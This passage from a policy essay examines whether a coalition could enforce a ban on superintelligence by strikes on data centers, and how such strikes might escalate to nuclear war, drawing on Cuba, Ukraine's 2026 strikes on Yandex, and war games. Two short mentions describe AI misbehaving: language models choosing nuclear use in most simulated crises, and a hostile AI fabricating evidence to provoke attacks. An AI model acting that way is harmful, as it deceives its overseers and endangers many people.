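| 1961 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States to the Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Return to border talks | No, then yes after a second threat |
| 1969 | United States to the Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
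| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No |

Three of the ten threats succeeded, but ten cases are too few to estimate the underlying odds with much confidence. The classification is also debatable. Britain and France left Suez, but Downes and Glaser think the Soviet threat was very unlikely to have been the reason. Some of the threats were also badly made. In October 1969, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for a settlement. To hide the alert from the American public, he kept it so quiet that it looked like a bluff, and Soviet leaders couldn't tell what he wanted.

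The Soviet threat to China in 1969 is the closest case to a threat over a technology. After fighting broke out on the border, Soviet bombers practiced attacks on models of Chinese nuclear facilities, and Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real strike. China, which had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a much smaller arsenal, returned to negotiations. But the Soviet Union had asked only for talks, while a ban would have required China to give up the facilities. China kept its nuclear weapons and went on building more.

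Downes and Glaser think both camps have neglected how states get into nuclear crises. A government that expects a nuclear threat and can't bear the risk will usually give in early or avoid the dispute. The governments still in the crisis when the threat comes tend to be evenly matched in strength and determination, so the outcome depends on what they learn about each other from then on. A larger arsenal helps most when the nuclear threat is a surprise, as it was for Japan in 1945, which didn't know that the United States had atomic bombs. Even then, having more weapons helps little once both sides can destroy each other.

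A coalition enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have published its red lines and argued about them for years, so a state that broke the ban anyway would already have taken the coalition's missiles into account. The coalition should therefore expect the states that do break the ban to be unusually determined. Its greater strength may not give it an advantage. Downes and Glaser cite work by Fanlo and Sukin, who argue that a weak state willing to confront a much stronger one probably cares a great deal about the dispute, which can make its nuclear threats more credible.

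A violator's threats can fail too. Perkovich's *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) reports that German researchers needed 257 pages to index Russian officials' nuclear threats over Ukraine and the international responses up to June 2023. Western governments kept arming Ukraine, though they refused to send troops to fight. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and attacked air bases that housed some of its nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats this as part of a trend in which nuclear retaliation is becoming a weaker deterrent to conventional attack. The episode is some evidence that a nuclear power may tolerate a conventional strike on its territory. But Ukraine was defending itself in a war Russia had started, and Russia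 might respond very differently to an attack by the United States.

### Why Cuba gave in and North Vietnam did not

The Cuban missile crisis is the most encouraging precedent for an enforcer. The Soviet Union had secretly installed nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States demanded their removal, and Khrushchev agreed within two weeks. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, in which both sides run a risk by waiting. Ellsberg, who worked on the crisis as a government adviser, warned against expecting the same success elsewhere. From 1964, American officials tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South by increasing pressure on it. They failed, although North Vietnam was far weaker than the Soviet Union and had no nuclear weapons.

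Ellsberg thought North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's, and the risk it perceived much lower. Soviet leaders could withdraw their missiles from Cuba without endangering their government or society, but North Vietnam's leaders considered the war in the South vital. The missiles were fully under Moscow's control, so nobody doubted that it could do what Kennedy asked. Officials believed that American bombing could quickly destroy them if Moscow refused. In return for their removal, Kennedy gave a secret assurance that American missiles in Turkey would soon be gone.

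A superintelligence project could resemble Cuba if the government regarded it as one useful program among many, controlled the laboratory and could get something valuable for closing it. It would be more like North Vietnam if the government thought its own survival depended on the project. Ellsberg reports that after the missile crisis, Americans counted about a third more missiles leaving Cuba than they had ever spotted on the island. So even in Cuba, an accurate air strike on the known missiles would have missed the others, and an enforcer might likewise bomb every data center it knew about and leave others running.

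He also saw that public support affects the bargaining. Congress, the press and American allies backed Kennedy firmly, which gave Khrushchev little reason to hold out. A reluctant public would probably have withdrawn its support after the first setback, and Khrushchev could have waited for that. A violator might likewise try to outwait a coalition whose voters doubted that AI was dangerous.

### Would nuclear blackmail over AI fail?

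In 2023, a critic of Yudkowsky's TIME article argued online that nuclear blackmail over AI would not work, and asked readers to imagine China using it against the United States. In this scenario, Xi Jinping declares that AI threatens human survival and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1%, because Americans would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would lead to more ultimatums, from China and from every other country that had seen the method work. The critic thought Americans would probably speed up their AI research, hide their data centers and neglect safety. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and AI would be no safer.

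The critic added that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could take gentler measures, such as sanctions, chip restrictions and enormous spending on safety research. A hostile AI might also trick governments into attacking one another by fabricating evidence of a hidden data center.

Several people replied that a treaty is very different from a sudden ultimatum. Its members would try diplomacy and sanctions before force. They would demand only that nobody train AI systems above a certain size, rather than use threats to extract one concession after another. And governments that had agreed to such a treaty would see the danger very differently from governments today.

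The critic answered by comparing two treaties, identical except that one allows attacks on data centers in nuclear-armed countries. The critic argued that the treaties would differ only if a nuclear-armed country started building, and that the enforcer would then be back to issuing an ultimatum. This overlooks that a government that expects an attack may never start building, and preventing a project is easier than stopping one. But the critic is right about what happens if the clause fails to deter. The critic also conceded that such a clause might work if an AI had already killed millions of people, because both sides would then take the danger seriously.

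The replies are strongest where they show how a treaty could make giving in less bad. In the imagined ultimatum, the United States would lose its AI industry and could expect further demands, while China kept its own industry. If Americans thought this outcome was 90% as bad as nuclear war, their critical risk would be 90%. Under a treaty that bound China equally and limited what anyone could demand, giving up superintelligence might seem only 30% as bad as nuclear war, so a much smaller risk would persuade them. A coalition could offer Russia similar terms even if Russia refused to sign, by keeping its own projects shut down and letting Russian inspectors verify this.

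## Escalation from a strike on a facility to nuclear war

Suppose Russia rejects every offer, and the coalition destroys the Russian data center with conventional missiles. The conflict could still escalate to nuclear war, even if both sides badly want to avoid one.

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, sorts escalation by how it comes about. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly raises the level of violence because it expects to gain. It is inadvertent when a government does something it considers within bounds but its enemy does not. It is accidental when something happens that no leader intended, such as a missile hitting the wrong target.

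### How a leader might choose to go nuclear

If a strike destroyed a Russian data center and Russia had other sites or planned to rebuild, its president might use nuclear weapons to deter another attack. He would be unlikely to target Washington first. He might instead fire one or two small weapons at the air base or ships that launched the strike, then wait. The coalition would have to choose between stopping, responding with conventional weapons, and firing a few nuclear weapons of its own. Both sides could escalate deliberately, each hoping that its latest move would end the fighting.

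Russia's published doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the country's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The loss of one facility would hardly qualify as such a threat, unless the president believed that only superintelligence could keep Russia independent. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so it would break that promise if it answered a conventional strike with nuclear weapons.

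### Retaliation against the enforcer's own data centers

A less drastic reply would be to destroy the enforcer's data centers. Even a coalition that had closed its own superintelligence projects would need data centers for banking, hospitals and ordinary AI.

Both sides have attacked data centers in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran that same month. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers, according to *AI data centers have become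 sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain for a second time on 21 July and justified the strike by saying Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

That justification is hard to dismiss, because one building can hold both military files and shopping data. Data centers are also easy targets. An insurance executive told CNN that they are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to protect them against bombs and drones. Owners instead rely on moving computing work to other sites.

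The exchange went on for months without becoming nuclear, which suggests that governments can attack each other's data centers without starting a nuclear war. That evidence is limited, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and the American-owned buildings it hit were in the Gulf. To retaliate in kind, Russia or China might have to strike data centers in the United States. The world's largest cluster is in northern Virginia, in the suburbs of Washington. If American radars detected missiles heading there, officers would have a few minutes to judge whether the targets were Amazon's servers or the Pentagon and the White House.

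### When a conventional attack endangers nuclear forces

An enforcer would probably have to suppress Chinese air defenses before it could bomb a data center deep inside China. Israel spent nine days destroying Iranian defenses before American bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and more than 125 aircraft took part in the American raid. China's defenses are much stronger, so a raid there might begin with attacks on radars, communications and command posts, some of which may also serve China's nuclear forces.

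James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this overlap entanglement. In "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018), he described how attacks on shared warning and command systems could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. The victim may think the attacker is disabling its sensors to prepare for a nuclear strike. It may also fear losing its nuclear weapons, or the ability to command them, and fire while it can. Or, if it had hoped to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before they were launched, it may act before it loses the sensors it needs to do so.

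A strike on a data center in China could escalate if American missiles first destroyed several radars to open a path for bombers. Chinese commanders could no longer see whether the bombers were heading for the data center or for missile silos, so they might send mobile nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to protect them. American satellites would detect the movement, but analysts couldn't tell whether China was protecting the missiles or preparing to launch them. The president's advisers might then suggest destroying the launchers with conventional weapons as a precaution. If the president agreed, China would start losing the nuclear forces its commanders had been trying to protect.

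In "Would China Go Nuclear?" (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge concluded that an American conventional campaign could threaten enough of China's nuclear force to give Chinese leaders reasons for limited nuclear escalation, especially if they also believed that American aims had grown. She was studying a long war, most likely over Taiwan. A single night's raid would do much less damage to China's nuclear forces, but an enforcer might have to raid repeatedly, since each attack may only delay the banned project.

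In "Dangerous Confidence?" (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese strategists mostly thought a war with the United States would stay conventional, because neither side could control a nuclear war once it began. This belief makes China less likely to use nuclear weapons deliberately, but it could also make Chinese leaders careless about conventional moves that frighten Americans.

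An enforcer could avoid fighting through air defenses by using long-range missiles, but the target country couldn't tell what the missiles carried. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some American submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress refused to pay for it, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

### False alarms after a real attack

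In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometers into the country and crashed without killing anyone. India blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The two countries were not in a crisis, so an accident was a believable explanation.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubited that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He would have found a false alarm harder to believe in if American missiles had destroyed a Soviet laboratory the day before.

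A false alarm is much more dangerous after a strike, because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe it. As a rough illustration, suppose a warning system has a 0.1% chance each day of giving a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If leaders put the chance of an attack at 1% on the day after a strike, they would conclude that an alarm from the same system has about a 91% chance of being real.

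Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide on a response, but maneuvering hypersonic weapons could cut that to under 10 minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article also notes that people under stress tend to fix on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials raised many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to drop them.

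In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection edited by Jim Mitre and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to one another faster than people can follow. He takes the name from the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Hotlines may be too slow to help unless governments prepare in advance, and he saw no public sign that they had done much to prepare. Automated cyberattacks and air defenses could turn a raid into a general battle before either president knew whether the data center had been destroyed, even if no machine had authority to launch nuclear weapons.

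### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Rival states may see a superintelligence project as more dangerous every month, which would make waiting riskier than it is with an ordinary military target. If the finished system could find and destroy all of their nuclear weapons, they would lose their second-strike capability and could no longer deter the project's owner. They might therefore prefer to fight before the system is finished, while they can still retaliate.

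Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI could undermine an opponent's nuclear deterrent. It might make the oceans "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, locate every mobile launcher, or help build a missile defense that could stop whatever survived a first strike. They distinguish these capabilities from AI weapons that would bring great advantages but leave the deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure.

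The most detailed case, Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), argues that nuclear arsenals have been safe because attacking them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side defending against missiles runs out of money first. But much of the price of aerospace equipment covers design, testing and paperwork, which AI might do. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, building a huge defense would make sense.

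He imagines a country with a large AI lead using the savings to build several systems at once by the mid-2030s. Dense constellations of radar satellites would look for the faint wakes of submarines, and other satellites would search the upper 200 meters of the sea with lasers. Underwater drones would follow the submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missiles that were still launched. He thinks accurate low-yield warheads might keep the death toll in the tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to striking first.

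Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that any of this would give an attacker enough confidence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they point out that seawater blocks radar almost completely and that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. The defender can also respond, often cheaply, by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers, or driving real ones at night. They consider cyberattacks on command networks a more plausible danger, but an attacker can't test one on a real nuclear network without risking war, and some countries have arranged to retaliate even if their networks fail.

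Fearon similarly argues in the RAND collection that a disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the same moment, with no rehearsal, so even a superintelligent planner couldn't give a reliable probability of success. He also cites Edward Geist's stronger claim, from a 2023 book, that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon is mathematically intractable, however good the computer. Decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender likes. If the weapons still became too easy to find, a threatened state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country.

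An attacker that is very likely to destroy each of a country's nuclear launchers may still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only 33% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

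Fearon's argument is strong against anyone who expects AI to disarm Russia or China soon, but weaker against a true superintelligence, because it relies on countermeasures that people can think of now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, borrow a comparison between people in this position and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could have any power we can imagine, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI work everywhere. Supporters of a ban might reply that they want roughly a milder version of this.

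### How the fear alone could start a war

Governments may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if that fear is mistaken. Pimpale expects that worried states would build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that states might let more officers order a launch, or set up "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A desperate state might even threaten to ruin the global climate by detonating a hidden stockpile where it is stored. Each measure makes retaliation more certain and an accidental launch more likely.

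The most dangerous period may be temporary. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI creates new military advantages with how quickly other countries adapt. If the advantages come faster, a country's deterrent could be in doubt for a year or two before its countermeasures are ready. During that time, it might see an attack on its rival's data centers as its only protection. It would also have to act quickly because, as Pimpale notes, sabotage does little good once the leading country has trained its most capable AI systems.

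Rendall and colleagues share Wildeford and Delaney's doubts that a government would go to war over AI, and add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

If the enforcers of a ban also obey it, the violator has no reason to fear that their AI will soon disarm it, which removes one motive for firing early. But the enforcers may fear that the violator's project will soon disarm them. They would then want to strike hard and soon, and might be tempted to hit the violator's nuclear forces as well as the facility. The violator would have to consider that possibility as soon as its radar detected the first missiles.

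### Making an exchange of sabotage safer

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that sabotage could lead to a wider war. They recommend a declared ladder of responses, remote data centers and transparency. They also recommend that governments improve their ability to sabotage by cyberattack, so that they rarely need missiles, and keep AI chips away from reckless states and extremists. Finally, they want governments to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

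The proposed escalation ladder includes only the attacker's actions. The victim may have a different ladder, on which a missile strike on a data center is just below a nuclear response. Governments could discuss their ladders beforehand, but each would have an incentive to exaggerate how violently it would respond. Secrecy is also a problem, because covert sabotage works best if the victim never learns who did it, and an undeclared attack is easy to misread or blame on the wrong country.

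Countries also put missiles in remote places. In 2021, researchers studying satellite images found three large fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern and western China, one of them near Hami in Xinjiang. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 advanced Nvidia chips in the western deserts, most of them at a compound in Yiwu, a county in Hami. Bombers heading for that compound could appear to be heading for the silos. Governments that follow the advice should therefore also keep data centers away from nuclear forces.

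Transparency has fewer drawbacks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could inspect sites and report only whether they comply, which would protect commercial and military secrets. This would also help enforce a ban if both sides trusted the inspecting AI.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (2025), a commentary on the MAIM proposal. Mutual assured destruction is fairly stable because each side can wait for an unmistakable attack and still retaliate effectively. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its chance to stop a rival, and it has to act on uncertain estimates of the rival's progress.

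Two of these critics have since proposed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack and sustain progress, an approach inspired by the measures that steadied the Cold War rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

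Resilience would make a race safer but a ban harder to enforce. If a country can lose several data centers and carry on, neither its rivals nor a coalition trying to stop a forbidden project would gain much by bombing one. The coalition would therefore want violators to be vulnerable to such strikes, but it could accept resilience for permitted uses, such as hospital and banking systems, if inspectors could make sure that nobody used the spare capacity for forbidden training.

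### Nuclear-armed states that absorbed attacks

Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states have become fairly common, and none has led to a nuclear response.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Iran | Militants in Pakistan | Pakistani strikes inside Iran two days later |
| April and October 2024 | Iran | Israel, with hundreds of drones and missiles | Israeli air strikes on Iran |
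| May 2024 | Ukraine | Two Russian early-warning radar sites | No clear separate response |
| August 2024 | Ukraine | Russia's Kursk region, by ground invasion | A conventional counteroffensive |
| May 2025 | India | Militant sites, then air bases, in Pakistan | Pakistani missile and drone attacks on India |
| June 2025 | Ukraine | Russian bomber bases | A large missile and drone attack on Ukraine |
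| October 2026 | Ukraine | Russian data centers | No nuclear response by early December |

Moscow had long insisted explicitly that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, as Kritik Bakış recounts, and Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases tested that warning. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20, with perhaps 10 destroyed. By either count, Russia lost part of its nuclear force, and it replied with conventional weapons. In 2024, Ukraine had also attacked radars that watch for nuclear missiles, and Acton worries about damage to such systems. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the attacks were clearing the way for a nuclear strike. If American missiles had hit the same radars, Russia would have had to consider that possibility.

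The fighting between India and Pakistan came closer to Acton's scenario. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir on 7 May. Within three days it was hitting air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases and announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal, then denied that it had taken place. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. There are some grounds for optimism in the fact that two nuclear powers bombed each other for four days and stopped, but the attacks had moved quickly toward nuclear command.

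In October 2026, Ukraine attacked Russian data centers almost exactly as an enforcer of a ban would. On the night of 7 October, its drones hit a Yandex data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Yandex is one of Russia's largest internet companies, and the site reportedly housed two of its three supercomputers for training AI (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Within days, drones also hit Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir. The first attack alone cut connectivity on Yandex's network to around 70% of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*), though Yandex moved much of the work elsewhere.

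Ukraine continued its strikes, and by the middle of the month it had hit what CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) calls Russia's top data center. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the attacks on Yandex and the bank Sber added to the troubles of an AI industry already short of chips and electricity. An Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) says the strikes derailed AI research. Fortune's version of that story, *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), says Russia has also been attacking data centers.

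This is the best evidence so far that a nuclear power can lose important AI facilities to a foreign attack without responding with nuclear weapons. It also suggests that cheap drones can do serious damage to a national AI industry, at least one that can't easily buy new chips. But Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI before the attacks, and there is no sign that its leaders expected Yandex's computers to win the war or make Russia dominant. A government that thought it was months away from superintelligence would have much more to lose from such an attack.

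The risk of escalation also depends on who attacks. Neither Ukraine nor Iran can destroy a nuclear power's arsenal, and Russia and Israel could hurt them badly with conventional weapons. The United States might be able to destroy much of Russia's or China's arsenal, so either country would have more reason to fear what would follow an American strike. Ukraine and Russia were also already at war, so another air raid was less of a shock than a peacetime attack would be.

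The risk may have been large even though no nuclear weapons were used. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that in the autumn of 2022, American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50% if Russian forces around Kherson collapsed. The forces withdrew in good order instead. A short run of good outcomes can't rule out a large risk. If each of seven independent attacks had carried a 35% chance of nuclear use, there would be about a 5% chance that none led to it. Ruling out a risk above half a percent per attack with the same confidence would take about 600 such attacks without nuclear use. A government that puts the danger from AI at one in a thousand needs the risk to be roughly that low.

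### What players do in war games

Because there are so few real cases, researchers and governments have used games in which people act as leaders in an invented crisis. The Pentagon ran one of the best known, Proud Prophet, in June 1983 with real American decision-makers taking part. According to Paul Bracken, a scholar who was involved, American players tried limited nuclear strikes, hoping the Soviet side would back down. The Soviet side fired back, the war escalated, and about half a billion people died in the simulated opening exchanges.

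Other war games have gone better. Reid Pauly studied records of 26 Cold War games in "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (2018) and found that American officials and officers were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the rules let them. In 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and MIT published *Confronting Armageddon*, which reports on 15 rounds of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, three of which ended in general nuclear war. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese players feared a humiliating defeat. Players who offered the other side a way to save face tended to do better, so an enforcer might want to let the violator lose its project without appearing to surrender.

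The game most relevant to AI is about cyberattacks. In "Hacking Nuclear Stability" (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players form cabinets of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. Some cabinets learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some had a secret way into their opponent's system. The researchers expected that vulnerable players might fire early, before losing control of their weapons. They found no immediate pressure to do so, but these players were more inclined to delegate or automate launch decisions. Secret access was more destabilizing, because players who had it trusted it too much and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively.

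This is mildly reassuring about a violator that fears for its arsenal, but less reassuring about an enforcer that believes it can neutralize the violator's missiles before bombing the data center.

AI players have been far more aggressive than people. AI Frontiers reports that in a King's College London study, language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. According to the article, this is weak evidence about real wars because no president is likely to let a machine make the decision. It could still matter if leaders asked AI for advice during a crisis.

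Players in all of these games face no real consequences, so they may be bolder than real leaders. They may also be calmer, because they aren't exhausted and afraid. The games are therefore more useful for showing how a war might escalate than for estimating how often it would.

### How many people would die

Nuclear war could mean a single weapon fired at a military base or thousands fired at cities. In 2019, a group at Princeton simulated a war between the United States and Russia that grew from a single nuclear warning shot. The group estimated about 34 million deaths and 57 million injuries in the first few hours, without counting later deaths from fallout, fires or hunger.

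Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and shrink harvests around the world. In *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) combined climate models with models of crops and fisheries. The table gives three of their scenarios.

| War | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
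|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The direct deaths depend mainly on the targets. The famine figures are much less certain, because nobody knows how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons and found that far less soot would get that high, so the climate would change very little. Other scientists replied that the model assumed too little fuel for the fires. Xia and colleagues also assumed that international food trade would stop and that countries would adapt their farming and diets only in limited ways. Better adaptation would save many people. The study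 largely left out the collapse of fuel, fertilizer and transport, which could kill more.

This uncertainty affects the decision to strike. In the favorable case from earlier, a strike has a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war. If that war would kill 360 million people, the strike saves lives on average once the chance of extinction from the project exceeds about 0.75%. If it would kill 5.7 billion through explosions and famine together, the threshold rises to about 12%. Two enforcers who agreed about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about whether to attack because they disagreed about how much famine the soot from a nuclear war would cause.

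## Past attempts to stop a weapons technology by threat or force

Predicting how an enforcer or a violator would behave involves a lot of guesswork, but past cases provide some evidence. In 1946, governments first tried to stop one another from building nuclear weapons. Since then, some have made threats, some have attacked, and some have considered attacking and then let the program go ahead.

### The Baruch Plan

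On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the few it had.

Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for making a bomb, separating bomb material without a license, or seizing one of the authority's plants. He insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council should be able to use its veto to escape punishment. He did not specify the punishment, though some of his advisers had discussed keeping a stock of atomic bombs for the purpose.

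Baruch had added these demands to an earlier American plan, written that March by a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Their version relied on early warning and the threat that other countries would resume making bombs. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, the others would soon know and could use the plants on their own soil to make bombs. Acheson disliked Baruch's additions because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

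The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He refused to give up the veto. Most UN members voted with the United States, so Soviet leaders expected that without a veto, America's friends would decide whom to punish. The American plan would also have given foreign inspectors and managers access to Soviet mines and factories. The United States would have kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls, and its scientists would always have known how to make more. Better terms might not have helped, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and he showed no sign of giving it up.

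The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. Baruch's threat could apply to the Soviet Union only after it had agreed to the plan, and a state that expects to be the target has little reason to give up its veto. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this objection by letting China and the United States each block decisions against itself, but as a result neither country might ever face punishment.

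### Bertrand Russell's proposal

Between 1945 and 1948, while only the United States had the bomb, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the Western powers should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined an international authority over atomic weapons, and be ready to fight if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give in. In a letter of May 1948, he predicted that a war would let the Soviet army overrun Western Europe and do irreparable damage there, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

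People disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war, partly because he contradicted himself. After he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. He protested that he had only urged a threat, and in 1953 he called the story a communist invention. Then, in a 1959 BBC interview, he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called. His biographer Ronald Clark read his statements from the 1940s as support for preventive war. The philosopher Ray Perkins argued in 1994 that Russell had proposed a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary.

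Perkins's distinction is valid, since someone who simply wants a war doesn't care whether the other side gives in. But the threat Russell proposed was unlikely to work unless it was sincere, so he was accepting a preventive war if Stalin refused. No Western government made the threat, and Russell dropped the idea after the Soviet Union got the bomb.

### The American monopoly

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in a memorandum soon after the war that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The United States had four years to do this to the Soviet Union but didn't try.

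One reason was that it had few bombs, about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people. The committee concluded that such an attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from taking much of Western Europe.

American officials also knew little about the Soviet program. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Officials who thought they had almost four more years would have felt little pressure to start a war immediately.

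President Truman also thought preventive war was wrong. In an August 1950 speech, his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for the United States to be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech, and a week later Truman told Americans that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The United States held the strongest position an enforcer has ever had over a rival, but it did not attack or even make a clear threat.

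### China in 1963–64 and 1969

William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate about China's nuclear program in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000/01). President Kennedy was more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb than many of his advisers were. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to stop the program, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. That July, Kennedy asked his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and showed no interest.

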